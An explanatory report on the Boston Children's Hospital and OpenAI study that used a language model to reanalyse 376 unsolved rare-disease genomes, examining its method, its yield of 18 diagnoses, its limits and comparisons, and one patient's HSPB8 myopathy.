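# The 18 diagnoses in the Boston Children's Hospital and OpenAI rare disease study: the conditions, the years of waiting and what changed for families

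## How the study reopened 376 unsolved cases

*LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield*, by Aaron Jaech and colleagues, appeared in the journal NEJM AI on June 18, 2026. The researchers, from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and the AI company OpenAI, took 376 cases of suspected genetic disease that specialists had already examined without finding a cause. They ran the stored data through o3 Deep Research, a general-purpose OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing and searches the published literature, and experts then checked its suggestions. Physicians eventually confirmed a diagnosis in 18 of the cases, or 4.8%. Much of the public detail about the method comes from OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the company's account of its own product.

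### Genes, variants and tests without an answer

The human genome is a sequence of roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, and contains about 20,000 genes, most of which hold the instructions for a protein. In OpenAI's panel discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, director of the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research at Boston Children's, said that between 8,000 and 9,000 genes have a known link to disease.

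A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence. Everyone has many variants, and most have no effect. *Variants and Health*, a MedlinePlus guide from the US National Library of Medicine, describes how the others do damage. A missense variant swaps one building block of a protein for another. A nonsense variant puts a stop signal partway through the gene's instructions, so the protein is too short. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one added or missing letter shifts every group after it and usually ruins the protein. Geneticists call this a frameshift. A deletion can remove a single letter or several neighboring genes.

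People have two copies, or alleles, of most genes, one from each parent. One damaged copy is enough to cause some diseases. Recessive diseases occur only when both copies are damaged, and the parents are often healthy carriers with one damaged copy each. A child can also have a de novo variant, which neither parent has. It arises while a parent's egg or sperm is forming or just after conception, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *De novo variants* (2026).

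To spot a de novo variant, a laboratory needs DNA from the child and both biological parents, a set that geneticists call a trio. *Genome sequencing reveals the impact of pseudoexons in rare genetic disease*, a study of 353 families, found a cause in 21% of the families with a trio and in 10% of those where only the patient gave DNA. A de novo variant is still only a possible cause. Catherine Brownstein, scientific director of the Manton Center's gene discovery work, pointed out on the panel that everybody has some.

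Laboratories mainly use exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding 1–2% of the genome, and genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of it. Neither finds a cause in most patients. Exome sequencing typically finds one in about 25–40% of patients and genome sequencing in about 30–40%, according to *Genomic Strategies in Pediatric Care* (Caelles-Gramunt and Pijuan, 2026). *Diagnostic and clinical utility of exome sequencing and chromosomal microarray in children* (Tengsujaritkul, Louthrenoo and colleagues, 2025) pooled published studies of children with developmental delay or intellectual disability and found a yield of 37% for exome sequencing. More tests and specialist review diagnose some of the remaining patients, but OpenAI estimates that roughly half of all patients still have no diagnosis afterward.

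Some cases go unsolved because standard sequencing reads DNA in short pieces and often misses large rearrangements, repeated stretches that have grown too long, and variants deep in the non-coding parts of a gene. In others, a laboratory may have the responsible variant on file but not recognize it, because nobody has yet linked the gene to a disease. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* reports that OMIM, a widely used catalog of genetic diseases, gains about 200 entries a year. The article also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which reanalysis, after a median of about two years, gave a diagnosis to 10% of people whose first analysis had failed.

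Only some of those second-look diagnoses come from new scientific discoveries. Microsoft's *Talos* describes an automated reanalysis tool that led to 241 new diagnoses among 4,735 undiagnosed people. Newly discovered links between genes and diseases explained 32% of them, and new evidence about particular variants explained 22%. Better filtering and analysis accounted for 45%, including cases where an earlier analyst had set the symptom filter too narrowly. So a fair number of old cases are unsolved because of how someone searched the data, and a more careful search might solve them.

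### The Manton Center's archive

Boston Children's Hospital and the Manton Foundation set up the Manton Center in 2008 as one of the first centers in the world solely for rare diseases. In the United States, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people. The center's Gene Discovery Core is a research study and a store of DNA, tissue and medical histories. People of any age can join for free by mail, email and phone, with a blood or saliva sample and their records, according to Boston Children's Hospital's *About the Gene Discovery Core (GDC)*. The center typically prefers to enroll both parents but does not require it, according to the hospital's *GDC enrollment process*. If its researchers find something relevant, they work with the family's own doctors to confirm it with a clinical test.

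Beggs told the panel that about 5,000 families have enrolled and that maybe 2,000 of them still lack a diagnosis. Some of the data had been accumulating for 10 or 15 years. Brownstein said in NBC News's *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors* (2026) that the hospital routinely screens its patients' genomes against newly identified disease genes but often finds nothing.

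The team could not start every case again from the beginning. Brownstein described the manual method on the panel. An analyst goes through the known genes in case somebody missed something, then looks for de novo variants, then pairs of variants with one inherited from each parent, then large deletions and duplications. For each interesting variant, the analyst checks several databases and reads the literature on the gene, and may find after several hours that the variant cannot be the cause. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that Brownstein spent six years on a single family during her doctorate.

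The study covered four groups: 200 cases of sudden unexpected death in children, 100 of neurodevelopmental conditions, 61 of neuromuscular disease and 15 of early psychosis. Many had already been through several commercial or hospital analysis pipelines and a discussion among specialists from different fields.

### One case, from packet to family

The team begins each unsolved case with a de-identified packet that lists the patient's symptoms as standard codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). For a child with weak ankles, these could include two codes Beggs mentioned, one for weakness and another for foot drop, which weak ankles cause. The packet also includes the patient's age and gender, any descriptive diagnosis from a doctor and, in some cases, a clinician's notes.

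Most of the packet is a table of variants. For each variant it gives the rarity, the predicted effect on the protein, the quality of the signal in each family member, and the classification in ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record their judgments of variants. Beggs gave rough figures for how the search narrows:

| Stage | What is left |
|---|---|
| The whole genome | about 3 billion bases |
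| Places where the patient's DNA differs | about 500,000 rows, with 20 to 30 columns each |
| After a human analyst filters out common variants | several thousand variants, up to 10,000, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes |
| After the model's report | usually two to six candidates |

The ordinary filter removes most candidates before the model receives the table, but the rest are harder to assess. Beggs and Brownstein each know a lot about a different small set of genes, and neither knows all 8,000. The model has some information about nearly any of them and can look up more. But because it works from the table, it would usually miss a cause that the filter removed or the sequencing never recorded.

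The team prompted the model to give the most plausible molecular explanation and to explain how the child's symptoms, the inheritance pattern, the evidence on the variant and the literature fit together. They wanted this in writing because a ranking of genes alone gives a reviewer no reasoning to challenge. Anthony (2026) reported in *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* that the model took about six to ten minutes per case. Beggs said that sometimes none of the model's candidates is right.

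At least two members of the team then review each candidate and settle any disagreement by consensus. They apply the ACMG/AMP rules, developed jointly by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. Clinical laboratories use these rules to put a variant into one of five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. If a child with muscle weakness has a rare variant in a muscle gene that neither parent has, and doctors elsewhere have reported it in patients with the same weakness, it would probably be classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A variant in the same gene that nobody had seen before might well remain of uncertain significance, and the child would then have a lead but no diagnosis.

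The study counted a diagnosis as confirmed only after a variant had been classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a laboratory certified under CLIA, the federal rules for clinical testing, had confirmed the variant, and the clinical team had returned the result to the family. Laboratory confirmation guards against errors in research data. It shows that the variant is present, while the claim that it causes the illness rests on the classification. The study's abstract, which accompanies a discussion-list post by Najeeb (2026), *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped*, states that the researchers fixed this definition in advance, so they could not relax it later for a lead they liked.

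### Trials on solved cases

Before turning to the unsolved cases, the team tested the workflow on patients whose diagnosis it already knew. The researchers ran each case twice because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In a mixed set of 51 rare conditions, the model found the correct gene and variant in both runs for 48. In a set of 57 neuromuscular cases, it returned the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45, or 79%. OpenAI does not explain why this figure was lower.

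The team also used 15 genomes from long-read sequencing, a newer method that reads DNA in longer stretches and can show which of the two gene copies a variant is on. The model identified the right gene in all 15 and both disease-causing alleles in 12. Finding both matters for a recessive disease because one damaged copy does not explain the illness.

These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the team was using the trials to develop the prompt. Suyash Shringarpure, a statistical geneticist at OpenAI, said on the panel that he and his colleagues looked for common mistakes, such as accepting a variant supported by too few sequencing reads, and added warnings against them to the prompt. When the share of correct answers rose to 80–90%, they thought the output was worth an analyst's time. The score of 48 out of 51 also came from solved cases, where someone had already found an answer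 in the data. An unsolved case may have no answer in its data, so the score didn't predict how many of the 376 could be solved.

The model also gave each answer a confidence score. The mean minimum score was 85.6 for cases it got right consistently and 42.1 for cases where its answer was wrong or unknown. Reviewers used the scores to decide which candidates to examine first, but the team did not treat them as probabilities. Reading a score of 85 as an 85% chance of being right would require calibration, which means collecting many answers with scores near 85 and showing that about 85% of them were correct. The two averages are not enough to show that.

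A calibration on solved cases would not carry over to unsolved ones either. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers get a high score. If the model is right in 90 cases out of 100, 72 right answers and one wrong one will get high scores, so a high-scoring answer is almost certain to be right. If it is right in only 5 cases out of 100, 4 right answers and 9 or 10 wrong ones will get high scores, so a high-scoring answer has about a 30% chance of being right.

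Brownstein also described a trial of 20 solved cases, a number that matches none of the three sets in OpenAI's written account. The model got 19 right. When the team looked into the remaining case, she told Spichak, "we were wrong." The patient had two genetic conditions, and the model had picked up both, while the clinicians had stopped at one variant. This is good evidence that the model could find something experts had overlooked, and it helped persuade Brownstein, who had been skeptical, that the tool was ready. The score of 20 out of 20 deserves more caution. By her account, the team went back to the one case where the model disagreed with the known answer, a check that could raise the model's score but could not reveal a mistake in the other 19.

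### Limits of the design

The study was a retrospective review of cases the researchers selected, so it does not show how the workflow would perform on new patients as they arrive. The cohorts also differed considerably in how likely patients were to have a single-gene cause. The team did not systematically evaluate structural variants, repeat expansions, deep non-coding variants or mosaicism, where only some of a person's cells carry the change. Standard sequencing tends to miss several of these.

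Reviewers could see the model's confidence scores while they judged its candidates. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, has found that doctors may keep trusting an AI's judgment after new clinical information shows it to be wrong. She told Spichak that such errors might be harder to detect in rare diseases, where there is little evidence. The ACMG/AMP rules and the laboratory test give some protection against a false diagnosis, but none against a reviewer passing quickly over a correct candidate because its score was low.

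The study also had no comparison arm. Nobody gave the same 376 cases to human analysts with up-to-date databases, or to an existing reanalysis program, so the study cannot show how many of the 18 diagnoses needed this model and how many needed only another review. According to the abstract, future work should include "comparator baselines." The Talos team did compare its own tool with Exomiser, a widely used program. The two were about equally sensitive when reviewers went through everything Exomiser had ranked, and Talos did better when they looked only at the top five candidates or the top one.

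The researchers did not measure cost, time saved or changes in care, and they did not count the false leads. A rough estimate from Beggs's figures is that if every case produced two to six candidates, there were between 750 and 2,250 in total, or about 40 to 125 for each confirmed diagnosis. Reviewers could surely dismiss many of these in minutes, and they could use the confidence scores to decide where to start. Microsoft reports a median of 1.3 candidates per family for Talos in its validation tests. Without a similar count from Boston, a hospital copying the workflow could not work out how many hours of expert time each diagnosis would take.

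## What the 18 diagnoses were and how many were new

Ten of the 18 diagnoses were neurodevelopmental conditions, which affect how the brain develops and works. Four were neuromuscular diseases, two were in young people with psychosis, and two were in children who had died suddenly. Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses without the research team knowing, so 11 were new. The counts and confidence intervals below come from the study's abstract, which accompanies Najeeb's post, and the genes and conditions come from OpenAI.

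| Cohort | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval | Gene or condition named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9–17.6% | None for certain |
| Neuromuscular | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8–16.0% | *HSPB8* (a form of myofibrillar myopathy); probably *CDK13* |
| Sudden unexpected death | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% | None |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7–40.5% | 22q11.2 deletion, in one case |
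| Total | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9–7.5% | |

The confidence interval shows how far a yield could be off by chance. The psychosis yield is the highest in the table but also the least reliable, because it is based on only 15 cases. One diagnosis fewer would have cut it from 13.3% to 6.7%, and one more would have raised it to 20%. The neurodevelopmental and neuromuscular intervals overlap almost completely, so the study cannot show which of those two groups would gain more from a second look. The difference between the neurodevelopmental and sudden death yields is probably real, because the top of the sudden death interval (3.6%) is below the bottom of the neurodevelopmental one (4.9%).

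### The diagnoses with a public name

The public accounts name a gene or a missing stretch of DNA for at most five of the 18 diagnoses, two of them clearly. Kyra Benton, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine, has a variant in *HSPB8*, and OpenAI counts hers among the four neuromuscular diagnoses. One of the two patients with early psychosis has a 22q11.2 deletion, meaning a piece of chromosome 22 is missing.

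The other three are less certain. OpenAI describes one patient with variants in both *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*, another with variants in *TTN* and *SRPK3*, and a third with a damaging variant in *CDK13*. It places the *CDK13* patient in the neuromuscular cohort but does not give a cohort for the other two, or say outright that physicians confirmed all three diagnoses. If all three were confirmed neuromuscular diagnoses, they and Benton's would make up the four in the table. This is a guess based on the count, but a reasonable one, because OpenAI discusses the two-gene cases before it turns to what the model found "in addition to diagnoses."

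At least 13 diagnoses therefore have no public name. They include both of the sudden deaths, the second psychosis case and most or all of the neurodevelopmental cases. Without the names, outsiders cannot tell how many of these diseases were well known, how many have a treatment, or how hard the responsible variants were to find. The gene *S1PR1*, which much of the coverage mentions because of a possible link to the skin condition vitiligo, is not among the 18. It is also unclear whether Stav Rones, a Manton Center participant with a neuromuscular condition, is one of the 18 patients. He spoke before OpenAI's panel about his search for a diagnosis, but he did not name the condition or link his diagnosis to the study.

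NBC News wrote "18 children" in its headline, but "18 patients" would be more accurate. Benton was an adult when the Manton Center called her in 2025. Some of the center's data are 10 or 15 years old, so other patients who enrolled as children have probably grown up too, although none of the accounts gives their ages. OpenAI describes the neuromuscular cohort as "people" and the neurodevelopmental cohort as children. Two of the 18 died before anyone found their diagnoses.

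### The mix of cases

Sudden deaths made up more than half of the cases but only two of the 18 diagnoses. Of the other 176 cases, 16 (9.1%) led to a diagnosis, nearly double the overall rate.

The overall yield of 4.8% depends on the mix of cases. If the team had taken 200 neurodevelopmental cases and 100 sudden deaths, instead of the other way around, and had solved the same share of each, it would have made 27 diagnoses in 376 cases, a yield of 7.2%, with the same model and reviewers. For a hospital with a backlog of children with developmental delay, the neurodevelopmental row is a better guide, though the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

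### Seven answers that someone already had

The researchers call a diagnosis a "rediscovery" if it had already been made outside their research program but was missing from the record they were using. For example, a family's local hospital might find the cause with a newer test, and nobody would think to tell the research center that had enrolled the child years before.

OpenAI and NBC News both count the seven rediscoveries among the 18 diagnoses. The abstract lists rediscoveries as a secondary output, which could mean that the seven are in addition to 18 new diagnoses. But the researchers call the 18 "new local diagnoses," and the word "local" makes sense if some of the answers were already known elsewhere. OpenAI's count is also explicit, and its staff were among the study's authors. If the 18 include the seven, the study produced 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases, with a confidence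 interval of roughly 1.5 to 5.2%. Neither OpenAI nor NBC News divides the seven by cohort, so the yields in the table cannot be corrected row by row.

Some public statements about the study don't account for the seven diagnoses that had already been made. Boston Children's Hospital writes that all 18 "had previously gone unrecognized," which cannot be right for those seven. Catherine Brownstein told NBC News that the model "got almost 5% new diagnoses" and that each one meant an answer for a family. The 11 new diagnoses did provide answers, but the families of the other seven may well have had theirs already, since a clinic would normally tell a family about a diagnosis.

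Brownstein still considers the rediscoveries vital. A research center that knows which gene is responsible can find the right patients when a treatment appears, but it can't do this if the diagnosis is only in another hospital's files. She wants those patients to be "first in line for any new technological development or any new therapy."

The rediscoveries are also useful evidence about accuracy. Unlike in the trials on solved cases, the answers were not in the researchers' records, yet the workflow led them to the diagnoses other clinics had made. The model could see each variant's ClinVar classification, though, and the laboratory that first diagnosed a patient may have already submitted the answer there. The accounts also give no count of patients whose outside diagnosis the workflow missed, so the seven successes can't be converted into a success rate.

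Even within one hospital, a diagnosis can fail to reach the patient's health record. Boston Children's has a separate program that reanalyzes the data of patients sequenced in ordinary care, which Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*. In five patients in its pilot, research studies had already identified the variant, but no report had reached the health record. Reviewers discarded nine promising variants in other patients before counting the results, because those patients' health records already mentioned them. The o3 study kept its seven, so the two totals are not strictly comparable.

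### The figure of "more than 40"

OpenAI's *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), a customer story published three weeks before the study, gives a larger number. It credits the hospital's AI work with diagnosing more than 40 previously unresolved rare conditions. The hospital calls the tool behind these diagnoses a "co-pilot geneticist," and it combines genetic data, symptoms and the medical literature.

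That sounds much like the study's workflow, and the 18 may well be part of the 40. But OpenAI does not explain how the two numbers relate, how many cases the hospital searched to reach 40, or whether every diagnosis met the study's definition of a confirmed one. According to NBC News, the team ran the 376 cases in 2025, so the hospital may have reached the higher number by running more cases since then. Nobody can currently calculate a yield from the 40, and adding it to the 18 would probably count some patients twice.

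### Whether an ordinary reanalysis would have found the same answers

The study had no comparison arm, so there is only indirect evidence on whether another reanalysis would have found the same diagnoses. Brownstein told the panel that some of the answers were very simple: a variant already known to be harmful, in a gene that nobody had connected to the patient's symptoms when the case first arrived. By the time the model nominated it, the diagnosis was "a no-brainer." OpenAI says that in several cases public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Any reanalysis using current databases should have had a good chance of catching these.

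A European project called Solve-RD has tried almost exactly that. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* describes an automatic search of stored data from 4,411 undiagnosed cases for rare variants already known to cause disease. The search returned an average of 1.45 variants per case, which disease experts and the doctors who had submitted the cases then assessed. They solved 120 cases, or 2.7%. The patients were different, so the similarity to Boston's 2.9% may be a coincidence, but the result shows that a search with no language model can solve a comparable share of difficult cases.

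Other diagnoses look harder to reach by routine methods. The chromosome 22 deletion was not in the list of variants, and the model inferred it from a run of poor-quality readings that an analyst might well have ignored. In the two-gene cases, somebody had to keep looking after finding one plausible cause. A more thorough conventional search might still have succeeded. *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* (James, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes a reanalysis of the genomes of 48 seriously ill children, followed by a separate search for missing or duplicated stretches of DNA. The separate search led to diagnoses in two children. The main search had already diagnosed one of them, and the team thought the deletion also contributed to that child's illness.

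The rest of the indirect evidence is the yield of other reanalysis projects. The table includes Talos, the Microsoft-backed tool described earlier.

| Study | Cases and how far earlier reviews had gone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 study, Boston | 376 unsolved cases; many had been through several pipelines and a specialist discussion | 18 diagnoses (4.8%), of which 11 new (2.9%) |
| Rockowitz and colleagues | 2,144 patients at the same hospital; most had only the original laboratory analysis | 33 likely diagnoses (1.5%), most not yet confirmed |
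| James and colleagues | 48 seriously ill children, mostly infants; first reanalysis, after 16 to 23 months | 2 diagnoses (4.2%) in the main search |
| Talos | 4,735 undiagnosed people | 241 diagnoses (5.1%) |
| Park and colleagues | 553 patients with neurodevelopmental symptoms, including those already diagnosed | 33 diagnoses (5.9%) |
| Solve-RD | 6,004 families without a diagnosis after sequencing | 506 diagnoses (8.4%) |
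| *Lessons learned* | 74 families whose cases a clinical laboratory had failed to solve | 27 likely causes (36%) |

The yields vary so much partly because the studies counted different things. The 36% comes from *Lessons learned from additional research analyses of unsolved clinical exome cases*, where researchers sequenced more family members and counted a "likely contributory variant" as a success, a looser standard than a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis returned to the family. In *Systematic analysis of inheritance pattern determination in genes*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2022) divided their 33 new diagnoses by all 553 patients in an earlier study, including those who already had a diagnosis, so their yield among unsolved cases must have been higher.

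Earlier review matters just as much, because each pass through an archive removes the easier cases and leaves less for the next tool to find. The Manton Center had already been reanalyzing clinical exomes by conventional means, had published a study on this in 2019, and had worked with the company Fabric Genomics on an earlier AI tool. This history supports Brownstein's view that 5% is a lot for cases that analysts had examined so many times. OpenAI also notes that similar studies of heavily reviewed cases report single-digit gains.

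However, a heavily reviewed case can still be out of date. Alan Beggs told the panel that the center had looked at many of the cases years ago, with the knowledge of the time, and had not had a chance to go back to them. In the other program at Boston Children's, reviewers found a candidate in 22 of 505 patients (4.4%) whom a now-closed laboratory had sequenced, mostly between 2015 and 2017, compared with 20 of 1,639 patients (1.2%) sequenced from 2019 onward. The same reviewers, using the same tool, found candidates more than three times as often in the older data. The age of the cases probably explains some of the o3 study's success too, and a conventional reanalysis in 2025 would also have benefited from it.

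Rockowitz and colleagues also deliberately used a very strict filter, so their low yield does not show that o3 was the better tool. At the time of their report, only one patient had received a confirmed pathogenic or likely pathogenic result. Five had received reports of uncertain variants that were likely to help their care, and 15 cases were still in progress. When doctors at the hospital had asked the original laboratory to re-examine particular patients' results, the laboratory changed its report for 76 of 440 patients (17%). The doctors probably chose patients they had particular reason to reconsider, and a changed report isn't necessarily a diagnosis. In ten of the 76, the laboratory only removed or downgraded a variant.

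The closest match for the neuromuscular cohort is the European project Solve-RD. Wüstner, Ellwanger and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases*, report a diagnostic yield of 9.1% for families with neuromuscular disease and 13.4% for those with other neurological diseases. Boston's 6.6% is lower than either, but with only 61 cases the difference could easily be chance. Another possible reason is that the European teams reprocessed the sequencing data with newer software. They also searched for variants in mitochondrial DNA, the small separate genome in the cell's energy-producing structures, and for the large rearrangements and repeat expansions that the Boston team did not systematically evaluate.

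Solve-RD's partners went back to the unsolved cases again after the main count. Over the next three years they solved another 134 neurological and neuromuscular cases, which raised the combined yield from 11.6% to 15.2%. In 21 of those families, the cause was a repeated stretch of DNA that had grown too long in the gene *FGF14*. Once researchers knew that this causes a late-onset loss of coordination, they could screen the stored cases for it. Brownstein and Suyash Shringarpure, the OpenAI geneticist on the study, hope to do something similar with a language model by rerunning old cases as new papers appear.

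The Korean study is the most informative about why diagnoses get missed. Only eight of its 33 new diagnoses depended on a disease recently added to the OMIM catalog. The other 25 could already have been found. In five of those, the original sequencing had read the relevant spot fewer than ten times, and the software had skipped it. In another eight, the answer emerged when doctors reconsidered the patient's symptoms. One of those eight patients had a variant in *CDK13*, a gene OpenAI also names in a Boston patient. For 11 of the 25, Park and colleagues could not explain why the first analysis had failed.

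James and colleagues had a similar experience on a smaller scale. One of their two main diagnoses had been missed because someone had mislabeled the data. The other became possible after another group published the same variant in a patient with the disease and a test on the child's cells showed that the gene was not working properly. Conventional reanalysis could have caught cases like these, and so could a model if the variant was in the table.

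The comparisons suggest that the Boston yield is ordinary for reanalysis. It is below the 10% average (confidence interval 6 to 13%) in the meta-analysis that *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites, and well below the 10 to 23% that *Missed diagnoses* reports for two large commercial laboratories, but it is close to the yield of several automated tools. A conventional reanalysis would probably have found a fair number of the 18, especially where a database already listed the variant. Only running one on the same patients would show whether it would have found most of them.

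### Outside experts on the yield

Adam Rodman, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who studies AI in medicine and had no part in the research, told NBC News that a yield of 5% is "truly meaningful." He thought the method could be used for screening, to speed up work on large backlogs. Chunhua Weng, a professor of bioinformatics at Columbia University who was also uninvolved, called the paper a "wonderful" contribution but stressed that people must still review the model's results rigorously.

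The moderator of HIFA, the health-information discussion list where Najeeb's post appeared, was less impressed. He complained that an article in *The Independent* had "hyped" the study by leaving out the total of 376 cases, and remarked that 18 out of 376 is less impressive than 18 out of 18. He was right about the omission, but nobody who works on reanalysis would expect to solve every case, and Rodman's argument about backlogs does not depend on a high success rate. If the Manton Center's 2,000 or so undiagnosed families have cases similar to the 376, a yield of 2.9% would mean about 60 new diagnoses.

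The o3 study did not measure how much expert time each answer took, but the hospital's other program tracked its reviewers' time. They spent an average of five minutes on each of 310 flagged variants, three minutes on each of the 57 that remained, and 20 minutes on a report for each of 42 patients. That adds up to about 43 hours, or roughly an hour and 20 minutes for each of the 33 likely diagnoses. The total excludes later work. In 24 of the 42 cases the team had to find a new clinician to take responsibility for the result, five patients could no longer be traced, and two had died.

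## Kyra Benton: a muscle disease named after nearly two decades

Kyra Benton is the only patient the public accounts name as one of the 18, and her case is by far the best documented. Her mother noticed the first sign at a karate class when Benton was nine and no longer getting as low in her stances as she used to. Benton was also slowing down at soccer practice and walking and running on her toes. Her pediatrician could not explain the weakness and sent her to a specialist, according to OpenAI.

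NBC News reports that a neuromuscular expert in New York City had no idea what disease Kyra Benton had. Her health got worse, and doctors at Boston Children's Hospital did not know either. She soon developed severe heart problems. At 13 she had a tracheotomy, an operation to open the windpipe through the front of the neck. By then she depended on a ventilator and used a wheelchair. Her condition has since plateaued.

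In the summer of 2025, a genetic counselor from the Manton Center called to say the team had found a frameshift variant in *HSPB8* and diagnosed a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a group of inherited diseases that weaken the muscles.

Benton must have been nearly 28 when she got the call. OpenAI says it came about a week before her 28th birthday, though a reposted copy of the NBC News story quotes her as saying "20th." Anthony gave her age as 28 in June 2026, which fits if she had turned 28 the summer before. Benton also remembered the caller saying that it had been "about 15 years." Fifteen years earlier she would have been about 13, the age at which she had the tracheotomy. If she had been nearly 20 at the time of the call, she would have been only about five, and her symptoms did not start until she was nine. Her muscles therefore began to weaken in about 2006 or 2007, and she waited 18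 or 19 years for a diagnosis.

### What goes wrong in the muscle

Muscle fibers contain myofibrils, long threads that shorten when the muscle contracts. Each thread is a chain of small units joined at plates called Z-disks. In myofibrillar myopathy, the threads break apart and proteins that belong in them collect in clumps. The fibers waste away, and fat gradually replaces them. Variants in at least six genes can cause the disease. NORD, a US rare disease organization, estimates that doctors find the responsible gene in about 20% of patients.

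*HSPB8* holds the instructions for a protein of the same name, which helps cells deal with damaged proteins. *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* (Rashed, Nath and Milone, 2025) describes how it works. A protein that has lost its proper folded shape tends to stick to others. HSPB8 attaches to the misfolded protein and keeps it from clumping. A second protein, BAG3, then brings in two more, one that may refold the damaged protein and one that can tag it for disposal. The cell encloses the tagged protein in a membrane and digests it. Muscle depends heavily on this system because contraction keeps damaging its Z-disks.

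The frameshifts known to cause *HSPB8* myopathy are near the end of the gene, so the cell builds most of the protein correctly before it reaches the error. It then misses the normal stop signal and keeps adding amino acids until it reaches another stop signal, which gives the protein an extra tail. Benton's variant probably works the same way, though OpenAI does not give its exact position.

In *Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy*, Tedesco, Peric and colleagues (2025) tested what a tail does by putting one patient's version of the protein into cultured nerve cells and comparing it with the normal version. Normal HSPB8 spread evenly through the cells, but the version with the tail formed clumps that trapped normal HSPB8, BAG3 and other parts of the disposal system. Proteins already tagged for disposal piled up. This would explain why one damaged copy of the gene is enough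 to cause the disease, since the faulty protein also disables the normal protein made from the healthy copy.

Samples from patients are harder to interpret. *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders*, a review, reports that muscles from patients with two of the known frameshifts had 40–60% less HSPB8 than normal and no sign of the longer protein. This points more to a shortage of HSPB8 than to a toxic protein. However, mice with no working copy of the gene do not develop the muscle disease, so a shortage is probably not the whole cause. The cause matters for treatment because extra HSPB8 might make up for a shortage, but if the faulty protein is toxic, the extra HSPB8 could get stuck in its clumps.

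### An unusual course for this gene

Researchers first knew *HSPB8* as a cause of nerve disease. In 2004 they found variants in a Czech and a Belgian family with distal hereditary motor neuropathy, in which the nerves that control the muscles of the feet and lower legs degenerate. Soon after, they found a variant in a Chinese family with Charcot–Marie–Tooth disease type 2L, which is similar but also affects sensation. In these families the weakness usually began between the mid-teens and the early 30s.

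The muscle disease typically starts between adolescence and middle age, with weakness in the muscles that lift the foot, and spreads slowly to the thighs, trunk and arms. The calves stay relatively strong, which could be why Benton walked on her toes. Otherwise her illness looks quite different from the standard description. GARD, the US National Institutes of Health's rare disease service, states in *Myopathy, myofibrillar, 13, with rimmed vacuoles* that the disease does not involve the breathing muscles or the heart, but Benton had serious trouble with both. Rashed and colleagues do report breathing failure in some patients, but in one family nobody needed a ventilator until about 10 to 40 years into the illness, whereas Benton needed one after about four.

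The team therefore saw her case as a possible "phenotype expansion," meaning the gene may cause a wider range of symptoms than doctors had recognized. OpenAI does not say which features did not match, but the obvious candidates are the disease's early start, its speed and the heart problems.

Other doctors reported similar patients at about the same time. Institut de Myologie's *A mutation in HSPB8 leads to axial and proximal myofibrillar myopathy* (2025) summarizes the first case known to have begun in childhood, in a young woman in China. Tedesco and colleagues then described three more patients with early and severe disease. The breathing figures below are the amount of air each person could blow out after a full breath, as a percentage of the expected amount.

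| Patient | First symptoms | Breathing | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyra Benton | Age 9 | On a ventilator by 13 | Severe problems, type not public |
| Young woman, China | About age 6 | 62% at age 18 | No disease reported |
| Man, Serbia | Before age 20 | Below 50% before age 30 | Severe thickening of the heart muscle; died in his 30s |
| Woman, Britain | Before age 10 | 50% | Heart muscle disease from age 4; has an implanted defibrillator |
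| Man, United States | Early childhood | Fell from 69% to 47% over about seven years | Normal, but an uncle with muscle disease died of heart muscle disease |

Benton looks much less like an exception next to these patients, although none of the four is known to have needed a ventilator in childhood. A frameshift can move the reading of a gene by one letter or by two, and in *HSPB8* the two shifts add different tails to the protein. Most of the variants reported earlier, mainly in people who fell ill as adults, add about 20 amino acids. All four in the table add a different tail of about 50. If Benton's variant also produces the longer tail, that might help explain why she became so ill so young. Four families are too few to establish the pattern, but publishing her exact variant would let other researchers check whether she fits it.

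The heart problems are the least certain part of the expansion. Tedesco and colleagues found no relevant variants in the genes known to cause heart muscle disease, which makes *HSPB8* the likely cause in their patients. But the British woman had also had Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels that can damage the heart. No one has said publicly what Benton's heart problem was, and failing breathing muscles can strain the heart by themselves.

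### Could an earlier analysis have found it?

When Benton came to Boston in about 2010, no analysis could have led to this diagnosis, because nobody had connected *HSPB8* with muscle disease. Even a complete genome sequence would have shown a variant in a gene known for causing weak feet in teenagers and adults. Alan Beggs also said in OpenAI's panel discussion that doctors used to be able to test only a few genes at a time.

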